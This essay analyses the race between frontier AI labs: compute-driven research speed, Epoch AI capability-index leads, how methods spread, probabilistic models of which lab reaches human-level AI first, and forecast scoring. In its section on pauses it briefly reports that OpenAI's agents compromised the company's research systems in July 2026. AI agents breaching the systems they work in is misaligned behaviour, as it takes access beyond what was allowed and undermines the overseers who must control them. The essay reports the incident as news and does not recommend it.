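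At that stage, σ no longer matters for a comparison between two labs with equally good algorithms. If one has 1.5 times as many chips and both divide them in the same way, the larger lab can run 1.5 times as many experiments and 1.5 times as many AI researchers. The constant-elasticity formula then gives it 1.5 times as much effort, whatever σ is. Today a lab with fewer chips can at least hire more people, but that would hardly help once people supply 2% of the work. The smaller lab would need better algorithms to keep up.

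Running the agents is still cheap compared with the rest of a lab's computing. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each used $2,000 of agent time a day for 250 days a year. At customer prices, this would cost $1 billion a year, or 2% of the company's planned compute spending in 2026. But if usage kept doubling every six weeks, the agents would cost $32 billion a year after 30 weeks. Cheaper models could lower the bill, but long before usage grew that much, the agents would be competing with experiments, training and paying customers for the same chips.

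Labs can't expand their total compute nearly that fast. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips because they have taken a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects that this share may become much larger within a few years. After that, total chip production would limit their growth more directly. Hiring eases only the first of the four possible bottlenecks that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training.

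*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour might replace human labour in research, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The conditions it gives for runaway progress therefore can't show that a lab could manage without more chips.

### Why automation may not change the order

A lab that automates its research first can pull further ahead in capability while its lead on the calendar stays the same. This can hold even if the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose each lab's speed depends only on how capable its own AI is, and in the same way for every lab:

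rate of progress = f(capability)

A follower two months behind has the capability that the leader had two months ago, so it now moves at the speed the leader had then. The same holds at every later moment, which means the follower retraces the leader's path two months late:

follower's capability today = leader's capability two months ago

In the table's example, each lab's speed doubles every six months as its AI improves. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from the follower's position today.

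| Months from now | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in capability | Gap on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2 months |
| 6 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 2 months |
| 12 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 2 months |
| 18 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 18.0 | 2 months |

If human-level AI is 60.6 months away at the old pace of research, the leader reaches it in month 16 and the follower in month 18. The gap in capability has grown eightfold, but the follower is no further behind in time than it would have been if both labs' research had stayed at a constant speed.

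The result depends on what causes the acceleration. If both labs speed up on the same date because new chips arrive or someone publishes a better method, the gap in capability stays the same but the gap in time shrinks. A lead worth two months of work at the old pace lasts two weeks when both labs work four times as fast. Real labs get some of their speed from their own AI and some from progress that reaches everyone, so the leader could pull further ahead in capability even as its lead in time shrinks.

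### What could still change the order

More compute could let the follower move faster at every level of capability. Suppose it moves m times as fast as the leader did at the same level, and that the leader's path from the follower's present level to human-level AI takes T months. The leader, two months ahead, needs another T − 2 months, and the follower needs T / m. The follower arrives first if:

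m > T / (T − 2)

| Length of the path, T | Speed advantage the follower needs |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 20% |
| 24 months | 9% |

By Greenblatt's formula, a lab with 1.5 times its rival's research compute, roughly OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025, would move about 20% faster if the labs were otherwise equal. It could overcome a two-month deficit if the path to human-level AI is longer than a year. With fully automated research and no duplicated work, the same compute advantage would make the lab 50% faster, and it could catch up on a path of just over six months. If duplication is severe (λ = 0.5), the path would have to be about 11 months. A lasting resource advantage matters more the further away human-level AI is, but OpenAI's may not last, because Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster.

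Leaks help a follower most when it is far behind. Epoch AI points out that even if a lab learned a rival's methods on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. The leak could cut a six-month deficit to three, but it would do little for a lab that was only two months behind. Stealing the finished model avoids the training time. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. A thief with fewer chips would catch up but run fewer copies of the model, so it would start to fall behind again.

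Secrecy keeps the leader's discoveries from speeding up the follower. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab can also keep its best model from the public, which makes distillation harder. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its use of Claude, while distilling DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model took about 4 billion. If the leader keeps its strongest models internal, followers lose that help, and a gap that used to shrink may stay the same or grow.

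A voluntary slowdown has the opposite effect. If a lab with a two-month lead stops all research for three months while its rival carries on, the rival ends up a month ahead. Real pauses tend to be narrower. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In August it restricted work on Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Most of the chips stayed in use, so the restrictions probably delayed OpenAI less than a full stop of the same length would have.

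Rules that bind every lab need not change which lab is ahead. If all labs stop and restart on the same dates, a two-month lead is still two months afterwards. The lead also stays at two months if each lab must pause for three months when its AI reaches a certain level. The follower catches up while the leader waits, but then has to wait too, so the leader restarts two months earlier. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The leader would lose much less of its lead that way than by stopping alone.

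## How long a lead lasts

The best public AI model usually stays in first place for about seven weeks. A lab can stay ahead for much longer, because it can beat its own record before a rival does. OpenAI has kept the lead this way three times since 2024, for about six to seven months each time.

### Changes of model and changes of lab

Epoch AI measures each lead on its capabilities index (ECI) as the number of days between the release of one record-setting model and the next. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and o1-mini the third, at 96. By June 2026, 17 models had held the record since GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The index leaves out models from before 2023, so earlier models may also have led for long periods, though Epoch AI thinks this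 unlikely.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, eight of those changes were from one OpenAI model to another and nine were between labs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since raised the number of changes between labs to eleven.

| Lab in the lead | Model that took the lead | Date | Days until another lab led |
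|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
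| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 26 by 5 December, now tied |

Ties make the last two rows less certain. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and the table still lists Astra as the leader because it came out first. On 26 November, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174.

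Since February 2024, a lab's median completed run in the lead has been 78 days. OpenAI led on 72% of the days in that period, Anthropic on 23% and Google DeepMind on less than 5%. No other lab has led. But Anthropic has led or shared the lead for most of the time since 9 June.

A lab that loses the lead can regain it. When Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, Anthropic was at the top for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the news site ProPakistani noted. Anthropic had gone 21 months without the best model.

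### Each lab's lag in months

The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, so a gap in points converts into months like this:

lag in months = 12 × (best score − lab's best score) / 14

On 1 September 2026 the best score was 162.48, by Fable 5, and the Chinese lab Moonshot's best was 157.33, by Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that 5.15-point gap put Moonshot 4.4 months behind. Release dates give the same lag in this case. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass 157.33, on 5 March, and Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months later.

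| Lab | Best model on 1 September 2026 | ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
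| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17 |

These lags depend heavily on who released a model most recently. On 17 November 2025, Google DeepMind was 3.8 months behind. The next day, Gemini 3 Pro put it 2.4 months ahead, but by June 2026 it was 6.7 months behind. In October 2026, its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which cut the lag to 2.6 months.

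Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives it 60 points on the firm's own index, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. In October, Google's best model was eight points behind Opus 5.5. Google had therefore caught up with October's leader, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored higher than Carbon.

The gap between the best Chinese model and the best model overall also varied widely in 2026. By the same conversion, it was 7.4 months on 1 January, 9.2 months at the end of April and 4.4 months after Kimi K3 came out in July. It has averaged seven months since 2023.

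Estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Nicolas cites Epoch AI's estimate of about four months since January 2026. Raw scores suggest a longer lag. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored one point more than GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was nine months behind the record when it came out in June. The rule for calling two models equal may explain part of the difference, since an open model can come within a closed model's margin of error months before it scores higher.

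Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a version of the index that covers only hacking and defence, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

### How methods spread

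Reasoning models show how quickly a method can spread. OpenAI released its first, including o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed 130 days later and scored higher than o1-mini. A day later, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored within half a point of o1-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed o1-mini in February 2025. Meta had no comparable model until Muse Spark, 19 months after o1-mini.

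Rivals often learn that a result is possible before they learn how to get it. OpenAI showed that its first reasoning models became more accurate when they spent longer thinking, but it hid their full reasoning and did not publish the training recipe. Other labs still knew which line of research to use their chips for. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. On average it will find the right one after 5.5 months. If a competitor's launch rules out five of them, the average falls to 3 months.

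Researchers who change jobs can shorten the search further. They can't legally take code or trained models, but they remember which experiments worked and which failed, and labs rarely publish their failures. In the example, a new employee who knows the right idea cuts the search to one month. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move to a rival lab soon after a discovery.

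A published paper reaches every lab at once, including those that can't hire staff away from rivals. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 and released the model. Another lab could then try the method on a small model, check that it still helped at a larger size and use it in its next big training run.

Training on a rival's outputs, called distillation, doesn't require understanding the rival's method. The follower sends many problems to the stronger model, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower can start only once it has access to the stronger model, so it can't copy work the rival keeps private.

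Shared chip suppliers spread faster hardware among labs more than they spread ideas. Nvidia sells the same chips to most of the leading labs, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Google's TPUs. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%, because the newer chips are faster. A better TPU helps both labs, so it affects the gap between them less than a chip that only one of them could use.

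Epoch AI estimates that even a lab that learns a method immediately needs about three months to train a model with it. Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and SpaceXAI were 4.4 to 5.4 months behind the leaders in September. Subtracting the training time leaves only about 1.4 to 2.4 months for them to discover or copy the leaders' methods.

### Uncertain scores and unreleased models

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new record. In eight of the nine changes of lab up to June 2026, the old and new leaders' 90% intervals overlapped. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, which was clearly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overlaps make the exact length of a lead doubtful, though they don't show that the models were equally good. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring only 0.3 points higher. If that result was an error, OpenAI's first run lasted at least 464 days,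 until June 2024.

Epoch AI's recalculations of the index can also change who held the record in the past. In the data from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, so Google still had the lead. The data from September 2026 put GPT-5.2 slightly ahead and include GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored two points more than Gemini 3 Pro. Google's lead now appears to have lasted only 23 days.

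Since November 2026 Epoch AI has used a method that handles close results better, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the method fits all the models and benchmarks together and produces thousands of plausible sets of scores. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of these sets in which it scores higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.1, which makes OpenAI's return to the lead in September one of the more certain changes in the record. The probability that Astra is better than Claude Opus 5.5 is only 72%.

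A single score can also undervalue what a lab does best. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. Lee found that Astra took the overall record while still trailing Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Software engineering may matter more than the overall record if the race depends on automating AI research, much of which is programming. A model can also lead the index without being able to replace skilled staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

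The most serious limitation is that labs have stronger models than the ones they release. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, two months before taking the overall record with Fable 5. An early version, Mythos Preview, scored 165 on the cybersecurity index, three points more than GPT-5.5. Anthropic may therefore have led in general capability too while OpenAI still held the public record.

OpenAI has published figures that allow a rough estimate of how far its private work is ahead of its released models. The figures are for log-perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. Parekh reads OpenAI's chart as showing about 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.016 a month between Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that rate, the 0.03 gap between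 GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model represents about two months of progress, or almost four at the slower rate since September.

That is longer than most leads in the public record. But it compares OpenAI's private work with its own public models, and each lab measures perplexity on its own data, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI's private work is ahead of Anthropic's.

### Signs that leads are getting longer

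The simplest sign of a lasting lead would be a model that keeps the record for more than 98 days, which none has done since GPT-4. To do that, Claude Fable 5.2 would have had to stay alone at the top until 15 February 2027, but GPT-6.2 Astra tied it within 17 days. A lab would have to beat OpenAI's 216 days in 2025. A run that long would be more convincing if the leader's score were also outside its rivals' margins of error.

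An unusually large jump could be an early sign. The trend in the September data predicted a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 scored 174, the top of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart caution that this is only one data point. The comparison mixes two versions of the index, which can differ by a few points.

If progress is speeding up, converting score gaps to time at 14 points a year will make followers look further behind than they are. Fable 5.2 scores eight points above Gemini 4 Argon, which is a gap of 6.9 months at that rate but 3.4 months if progress is twice as fast. A better test is how long followers take to match a particular score, since a gap in capability can grow while the gap in time stays the same. Chinese labs were between 4.4 and 9.2 months behind at the dates measured in 2026. If that range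 holds, one of them should match GPT-6 Astra between mid-January and early June 2027. If none has done so by that summer, the leaders' lead in time is probably growing.

Public scores might not show the change if labs start keeping their best models to themselves for longer. Rivals would seem to be catching up with the public models even as the private leads grew. To detect this, outsiders would need to know when each lab finished training a model as well as the model's release date.

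## How much probability a lead justifies

A lab that leads on compute, or whose models are a couple of months ahead, has roughly a 25–50% chance of being first to human-level AI. Three simple models give answers in or near this range under most reasonable assumptions. Most of their figures cover only the five American labs with compute estimates, so any probability given to other labs lowers these numbers.

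### Shares of compute

Economists have modelled races to a discovery since the 1970s, usually as patent races. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for research that finishes on a random date, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. The dates follow an exponential distribution, so a firm that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in the next month however long it has been trying. This chance is the firm's success rate, λ.

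A lab's chance of being first is then its share of all the labs' success rates added together:

1. The chance that lab i has not finished by time t is e^(−λᵢt).
2. The chance that no lab has finished by then is the product of these terms, e^(−Λt), where Λ is the sum of all the rates.
3. The chance that lab i wins in the short interval dt after t is e^(−Λt) × λᵢ dt, because nobody can have finished earlier and lab i must finish now.
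4. Adding this up over all possible times gives λᵢ / Λ.

If one lab has a success rate of 3% a month and its only rival has 1%, the first lab wins 75% of the time.

To apply this to AI labs, suppose that the success rate rises as compute to the power r:

P(lab i is first) = computeᵢ^r / (sum of compute^r over all labs)

If r is 0, compute makes no difference, and if r is 1, twice the compute gives twice the success rate. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes a research tournament in which r is 1. Each firm pays for a number of independent trials, the best idea wins, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the trials. If extra chips partly repeat experiments the lab has already run, r is below 1. If small labs can't run some of the important experiments at all, r could be above 1.

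The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's median estimates of compute in December 2025.

| Lab | Compute (million H100e) | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 20% | 28% | 36% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 20% | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 20% | 19% | 17% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 20% | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

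The evidence on research speed points to the lower values of r. For labs with equal labour, Greenblatt's formula implies r = 0.45, which gives OpenAI only a 24% chance. The patent-race models that Jia and colleagues discuss match the table's formula only when r is at most 1, so they don't support its last two columns.

A higher r is easier to defend as a statement about luck. Jia and colleagues report that the same formula applies when random factors multiply each contestant's effort, and that the power is higher when there is less randomness. For AI labs, r then combines two quantities:

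r = (how strongly compute raises a lab's speed) × (how regular its progress is)

If a lab's finishing time follows an exponential distribution, the regularity is 1 and the standard deviation equals the average. A lab that expects to need two years could easily take four. That seems like too much variation for organisations that release a better model every few months. At a regularity of 4, the standard deviation is 28% of the average, or about seven months in a two-year race. If a lab's speed also rose in proportion to its compute, r would be 4 and OpenAI's chance would be 50%.

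Errors in the compute estimates matter less than the choice of r. With r = 1 and the other labs at their medians, OpenAI's chance is 22% if its compute is at the bottom of its 90% interval and 33% if it is at the top. Adding the roughly one million H100e that all Chinese companies owned lowers the central figure from 28% to 24%.

These are chances of being first whenever the race ends. With a deadline, Loury's model gives:

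P(lab i wins by time t) = (λᵢ / Λ) × (1 − e^(−Λt))

In this model, a lab's share of wins is the same whether success comes early or late. If there is a 50% chance that somebody succeeds within three years, a lab with a 28% share therefore has a 14% chance of winning by then.

### Rivals react to each other

The constant success rate has an unrealistic consequence: past work counts for nothing. A lab that has spent five years getting close to human-level AI has no advantage over a newcomer with the same number of chips. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, corrects this by making the success rate depend on both current effort and accumulated knowledge:

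success rate = λ × current effort + γ × knowledge^ψ

Here λ sets how much current effort matters, γ sets how much past work matters, and ψ sets whether each extra unit of knowledge helps more or less than the one before. Firms choose their effort as the race goes on. The leader's knowledge gives it a good chance of success even if it spends less, so it tends to ease off, and the follower eventually works harder. The follower may still work less than the leader early on if knowledge has increasing returns.

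Older models predicted that a follower would give up. Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even the smallest head start can keep a rival out when both firms would lose money by racing all the way to a discovery. In models where a project has several stages with random completion times, the follower stays in but spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind.

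AI labs have reacted to falling behind in ways that can either shrink a rival's lead or make it permanent. Meta hired a new team after Llama 4, while SpaceX rented out chips that its own lab could have used. A forecaster who fixes each lab's share of compute at its 2025 level will miss these reactions.

### Head starts and luck

The compute formula depends on the ratio between labs, so nothing changes if every lab doubles its compute. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, contrasts contests of this kind with contests that depend on the difference between the two sides. For a race between labs, the natural difference is the number of months between them:

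lab's finishing date = shared date + lab's delay + lab's luck

The shared date depends on whatever speeds up or slows down every lab, such as the difficulty of the problem, the supply of chips and new laws, so it cancels out when we compare two labs. Someone unsure whether human-level AI will arrive in 2027 or 2040 could therefore still be confident about which lab will get there first. Only luck that affects just one lab can change the order. A lab might lose a key researcher, waste months on a failed training run or make a discovery that its rivals miss.

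If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each lab, the leader's chance against one rival is:

P(leader is first) = Φ(lead / (σ√2))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Against four equal rivals, the leader has to beat whichever one is luckiest:

P(leader is first) = average of Φ(x + lead / σ)^4 over the leader's luck x

The table gives the results for a two-month lead.

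| Standard deviation of each lab's luck | Against one rival | Against four equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 79% |
| 2 months | 76% | 49% |
| 4 months | 64% | 33% |
| 6 months | 59% | 29% |

The labs' recent history suggests that luck can shift a lab's position by several months rather than one. Google DeepMind's position worsened by about nine months between November 2025 and June 2026, while Anthropic went from more than four months behind in December to first place in June. Release dates exaggerate these swings, and some of the movement came from plans and spending that a well-informed forecaster could have predicted.

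Luck also has more time to build up in a longer race. If each month's luck is independent of the last, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of time, so a standard deviation of two months after one year becomes four months after four years. A lab two months ahead of four equal rivals then has a 49% chance of getting there first if human-level AI is a year away, and 33% if it is four years away.

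*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries racing to build superintelligence and finds a similar pattern, in which a small advantage is more decisive when the technology is less uncertain. The model also lets countries stop racing, an option the bell curve leaves out. Under some conditions, the frontrunner stops for fear of a catastrophe, but the country behind keeps going. If AI labs behave this way, the leader's chance of finishing first is lower than its technical lead implies.

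### Turning compute into months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for converting extra compute into a head start, which makes the two models easier to compare. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speeds up as the AI improves. At a given level of capability, four times the research compute only doubles the speed of progress.

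At full speed, a lab takes 18 months from start to finish. With half as much research compute, it takes 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

If the labs start level, have equally good methods and spend the same share of their compute on research, Gan's formula and Epoch AI's medians imply that OpenAI would finish half a month before Google DeepMind, 2.2 months before Anthropic, 3.3 months before Meta and 6.3 months before SpaceXAI. With these leads, the head-start model gives OpenAI a 49% chance of being first if luck has a standard deviation of two months, and a 32% chance if the standard deviation is six months.

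These results are close to those from the compute formula with r between about 1 and 4, but they don't independently confirm them, since both use the same compute estimates. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the end point is well beyond human-level AI.

Gan also has a formula for a lab's chance of winning the market, in which each month of lead multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. If the formula described being first instead, it would imply that luck shifts arrival times with a standard deviation of about 17 months, and a lab with a two-month lead over four rivals would have only about a 22% chance of being first. But the 55% is the chance of winning the market, which a lab that arrives later can still do if customers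 switch. Gan also chose 1.08 so that labs in the model would spend half their compute on research, and didn't estimate it from past races.

We can also estimate each lab's chances from the quality of its released models instead of its compute. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic was 0.7 months ahead of OpenAI and between 4.6 and 6.3 months ahead of the other three American labs. With that lead, the head-start model gives Anthropic a 58% chance of being first if luck varies by two months, and 37% if it varies by six. By 26 November, OpenAI had caught up. Two level labs with equally variable luck have equal chances, so neither can have more than a 50% chance, however far behind the other labs are.

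### Adding up the possible dates

A lab's position can change before human-level AI arrives, so its chance of being first depends on the date. To get an overall probability, a forecaster can divide the future into periods and add up the results:

P(lab is first) = sum over periods of P(human-level AI arrives then) × P(lab leads then)

Here, the lab that leads in a period is the one that would reach human-level AI first if any lab reached it in that period. This example is for a lab that is ahead today.

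| Period | Chance that human-level AI arrives then | Chance that the lab leads then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, by the end of 2027 | 50% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Middle, 2028–2030 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Late, after 2030 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 35.5% |

The result is about 36%, well below the 45% that the lab's present position would justify if human-level AI were certain to arrive soon. The 20% figure for a late arrival is based on the five labs being equal by then. A forecaster who expects new competitors should use a lower figure.

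People who agree completely about the labs can still disagree about which will win if they expect human-level AI at different dates. If someone assigns the three periods probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% and keeps the other figures, the lab's overall chance falls to 25.5%.

The chance of leading can also rise over time. Because Google depends less on investors than OpenAI and Anthropic do, someone might give Google DeepMind 15%, 25% and 35% in the three periods. With the dates in the table, its overall chance would be 22%, and later dates would raise it.

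Within each period, the chances of being first must sum to 100% across all labs, including newcomers. If human-level AI may never arrive, the probabilities of the arrival dates will sum to less than 100%, and the result will be the chance that human-level AI arrives and the lab reaches it first.

### Past technology races

Past races offer a rough check on whether the side with more money usually wins. The last column of the table gives the richer side's chance of winning if each side's chance is proportional to its spending, which is the compute formula with r = 1.

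| Race | Spending | Who was first | Richer side's predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Samuel Langley, about $70,000; Wright brothers, under $1,000 | Wright brothers | 99% |
| Atomic bomb | United States, about $2 billion; Germany, about a thousandth of that | United States | 99.9% |
| Human genome, whole programmes | Public project, about $3 billion; Celera, about $300 million | Disputed | 91% |
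| Human genome, first draft only | About $300 million each | Disputed | 50% |

Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money than the Wrights and a better record. In 1896 a small unpiloted aircraft of his had flown nearly a mile. Much of the money for his larger, piloted version came from the government (Grinder and Cooper, 2017, *Winning Without Subsidies*). He enlarged his earlier design about fourfold, and the structure couldn't support itself at that size. It collapsed and fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December (Smithsonian Magazine), nine days before the Wrights flew.

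The atomic bomb shows how money can reduce the effect of bad luck. The American project worked on several ways of producing bomb material at once, so it could survive the failure of any one. But German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, so the American victory is weak evidence of what a tenfold or twofold advantage would achieve between determined rivals.

Whether the race to sequence the human genome was an upset depends on how we define first and which spending we count. Doraszelski treats Celera, a private company that joined the race in 1998, as an underdog that beat the public Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000. But the two announced their drafts together that June, Celera used the public project's data, and the public project finished its more complete version in 2003. The public project's $3 billion budget also covered many years of other research,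 and its draft cost roughly as much as Celera's. The race was therefore an upset if we credit Celera with the win and compare whole budgets, but a near-tie between equals if we compare only the drafts.

A few hand-picked cases like these can support almost any view of how much money matters. Flight and the bomb together are about 18 times as likely to have turned out as they did under r = 0, where spending makes no difference, as under r = 1, because the Wrights were so unlikely to win under r = 1. The bomb alone favours r = 1 by two to one. People remember the Wrights partly because they beat a richer rival, so a list of famous races probably contains too many upsets. A list of successful government projects would have the opposite bias.

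A better test is to look at every race of one kind. *Cash Breeds Success*, by Schroth and Szalay, studied races for American drug and medical patents from 1975 to 1999, with 14 likely competitors in each. It predicted the winner from each firm's finances before the patent, controlling for patenting experience. In races for the most cited patents from 1995 to 1999, the average firm had an 8% chance of winning. Having one standard deviation more cash raised that chance by 4.7 percentage points, to almost 13%, and a similar increase in total assets roughly doubled it.

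Richer drug firms therefore won more often, but any one of them still lost most of its races. The same change in odds would raise an AI lab's chance of winning from 20% to a little under 30%. The comparison is loose, because a firm's cash isn't its spending on one project, and a drug patent is a much smaller goal than human-level AI. Schroth and Szalay also had to infer which firms were competing, and their method includes firms with little past success only in the races those firms won, which introduces some selection bias.

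### What a 60% forecast requires

A forecaster who gives one lab a 60% or greater chance of reaching human-level AI first has to make at least one strong assumption about compute, the size of the lead or the date.

- With the compute figures for December 2025, r would have to be about 6.3. Doubling a lab's compute would then multiply its success rate by almost 80. If speed rises only as compute to the power 0.45, this requires luck of about 9% of the expected time, or two months in a two-year race.
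- If r is 1, the lab needs 1.5 times as much compute as all its rivals combined. OpenAI would have needed about 6.6 million H100e in December 2025, nearly four times its estimated total.
- Against four equal rivals, the lab's lead has to be about one and a third times the standard deviation of luck. That is eight months if the standard deviation is six.
- With the dates in the example above, and 30% and 20% for the later periods, the lab's chance of leading in the near period would have to be 94%. If the near period has an 80% chance, the middle 15% and the late 5%, 68% is enough.

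Predicting that a particular lab will win adds another uncertainty, because outsiders don't know which lab has the most compute. Suppose the compute leader has a 60% chance of being first, and there is a 60% chance that OpenAI is that leader. If OpenAI has a 15% chance of being first when it isn't the leader, its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 42%. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect the lab with the most compute to win without expecting OpenAI to win.

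A 60% probability for the leader is easiest to justify if the race is short. If luck has a standard deviation of two months over a year, its standard deviation over six months is only 1.4 months, and a two-month lead over four equal rivals then gives the leader a 63% chance of finishing first. Automated research could shorten the race this much without shrinking the leader's head start in months. The forecaster would still need evidence that one lab is two months ahead of all the others, counting unreleased models.

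## How forecasts of the leading lab have turned out

Forecasts of which lab will have the best model on a given date have mostly been good when made a few weeks ahead, but some made many months ahead did worse than giving every lab the same chance. Forecasts of which lab will reach human-level AI first can't be scored yet, because no lab has done it.

### How to score a forecast

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose OpenAI has the best model at the end of 10 out of 20 months. Ana gives OpenAI a 50% chance every month. Ben gives it 80% in ten of the months, and it leads in eight of them. He gives it 20% in the other ten, and it leads in two. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful because they help separate the months when OpenAI leads from the months when it doesn't, a skill forecasters call discrimination.

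Two common scores reward both qualities:

Brier score = sum over all options of (probability − outcome)²

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the option that happened)

The outcome is coded as 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the rest. A perfect forecast has a Brier score and a logarithmic score of 0. Worse forecasts have higher Brier scores, up to 2, and lower logarithmic scores.

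Ana's Brier score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 every month. Ben's is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 in the 16 months when the likelier option happened and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 in the other four, for an average of 0.32. Ana's average logarithmic score is −0.69 and Ben's is −0.50, so Ben scores better on both measures.

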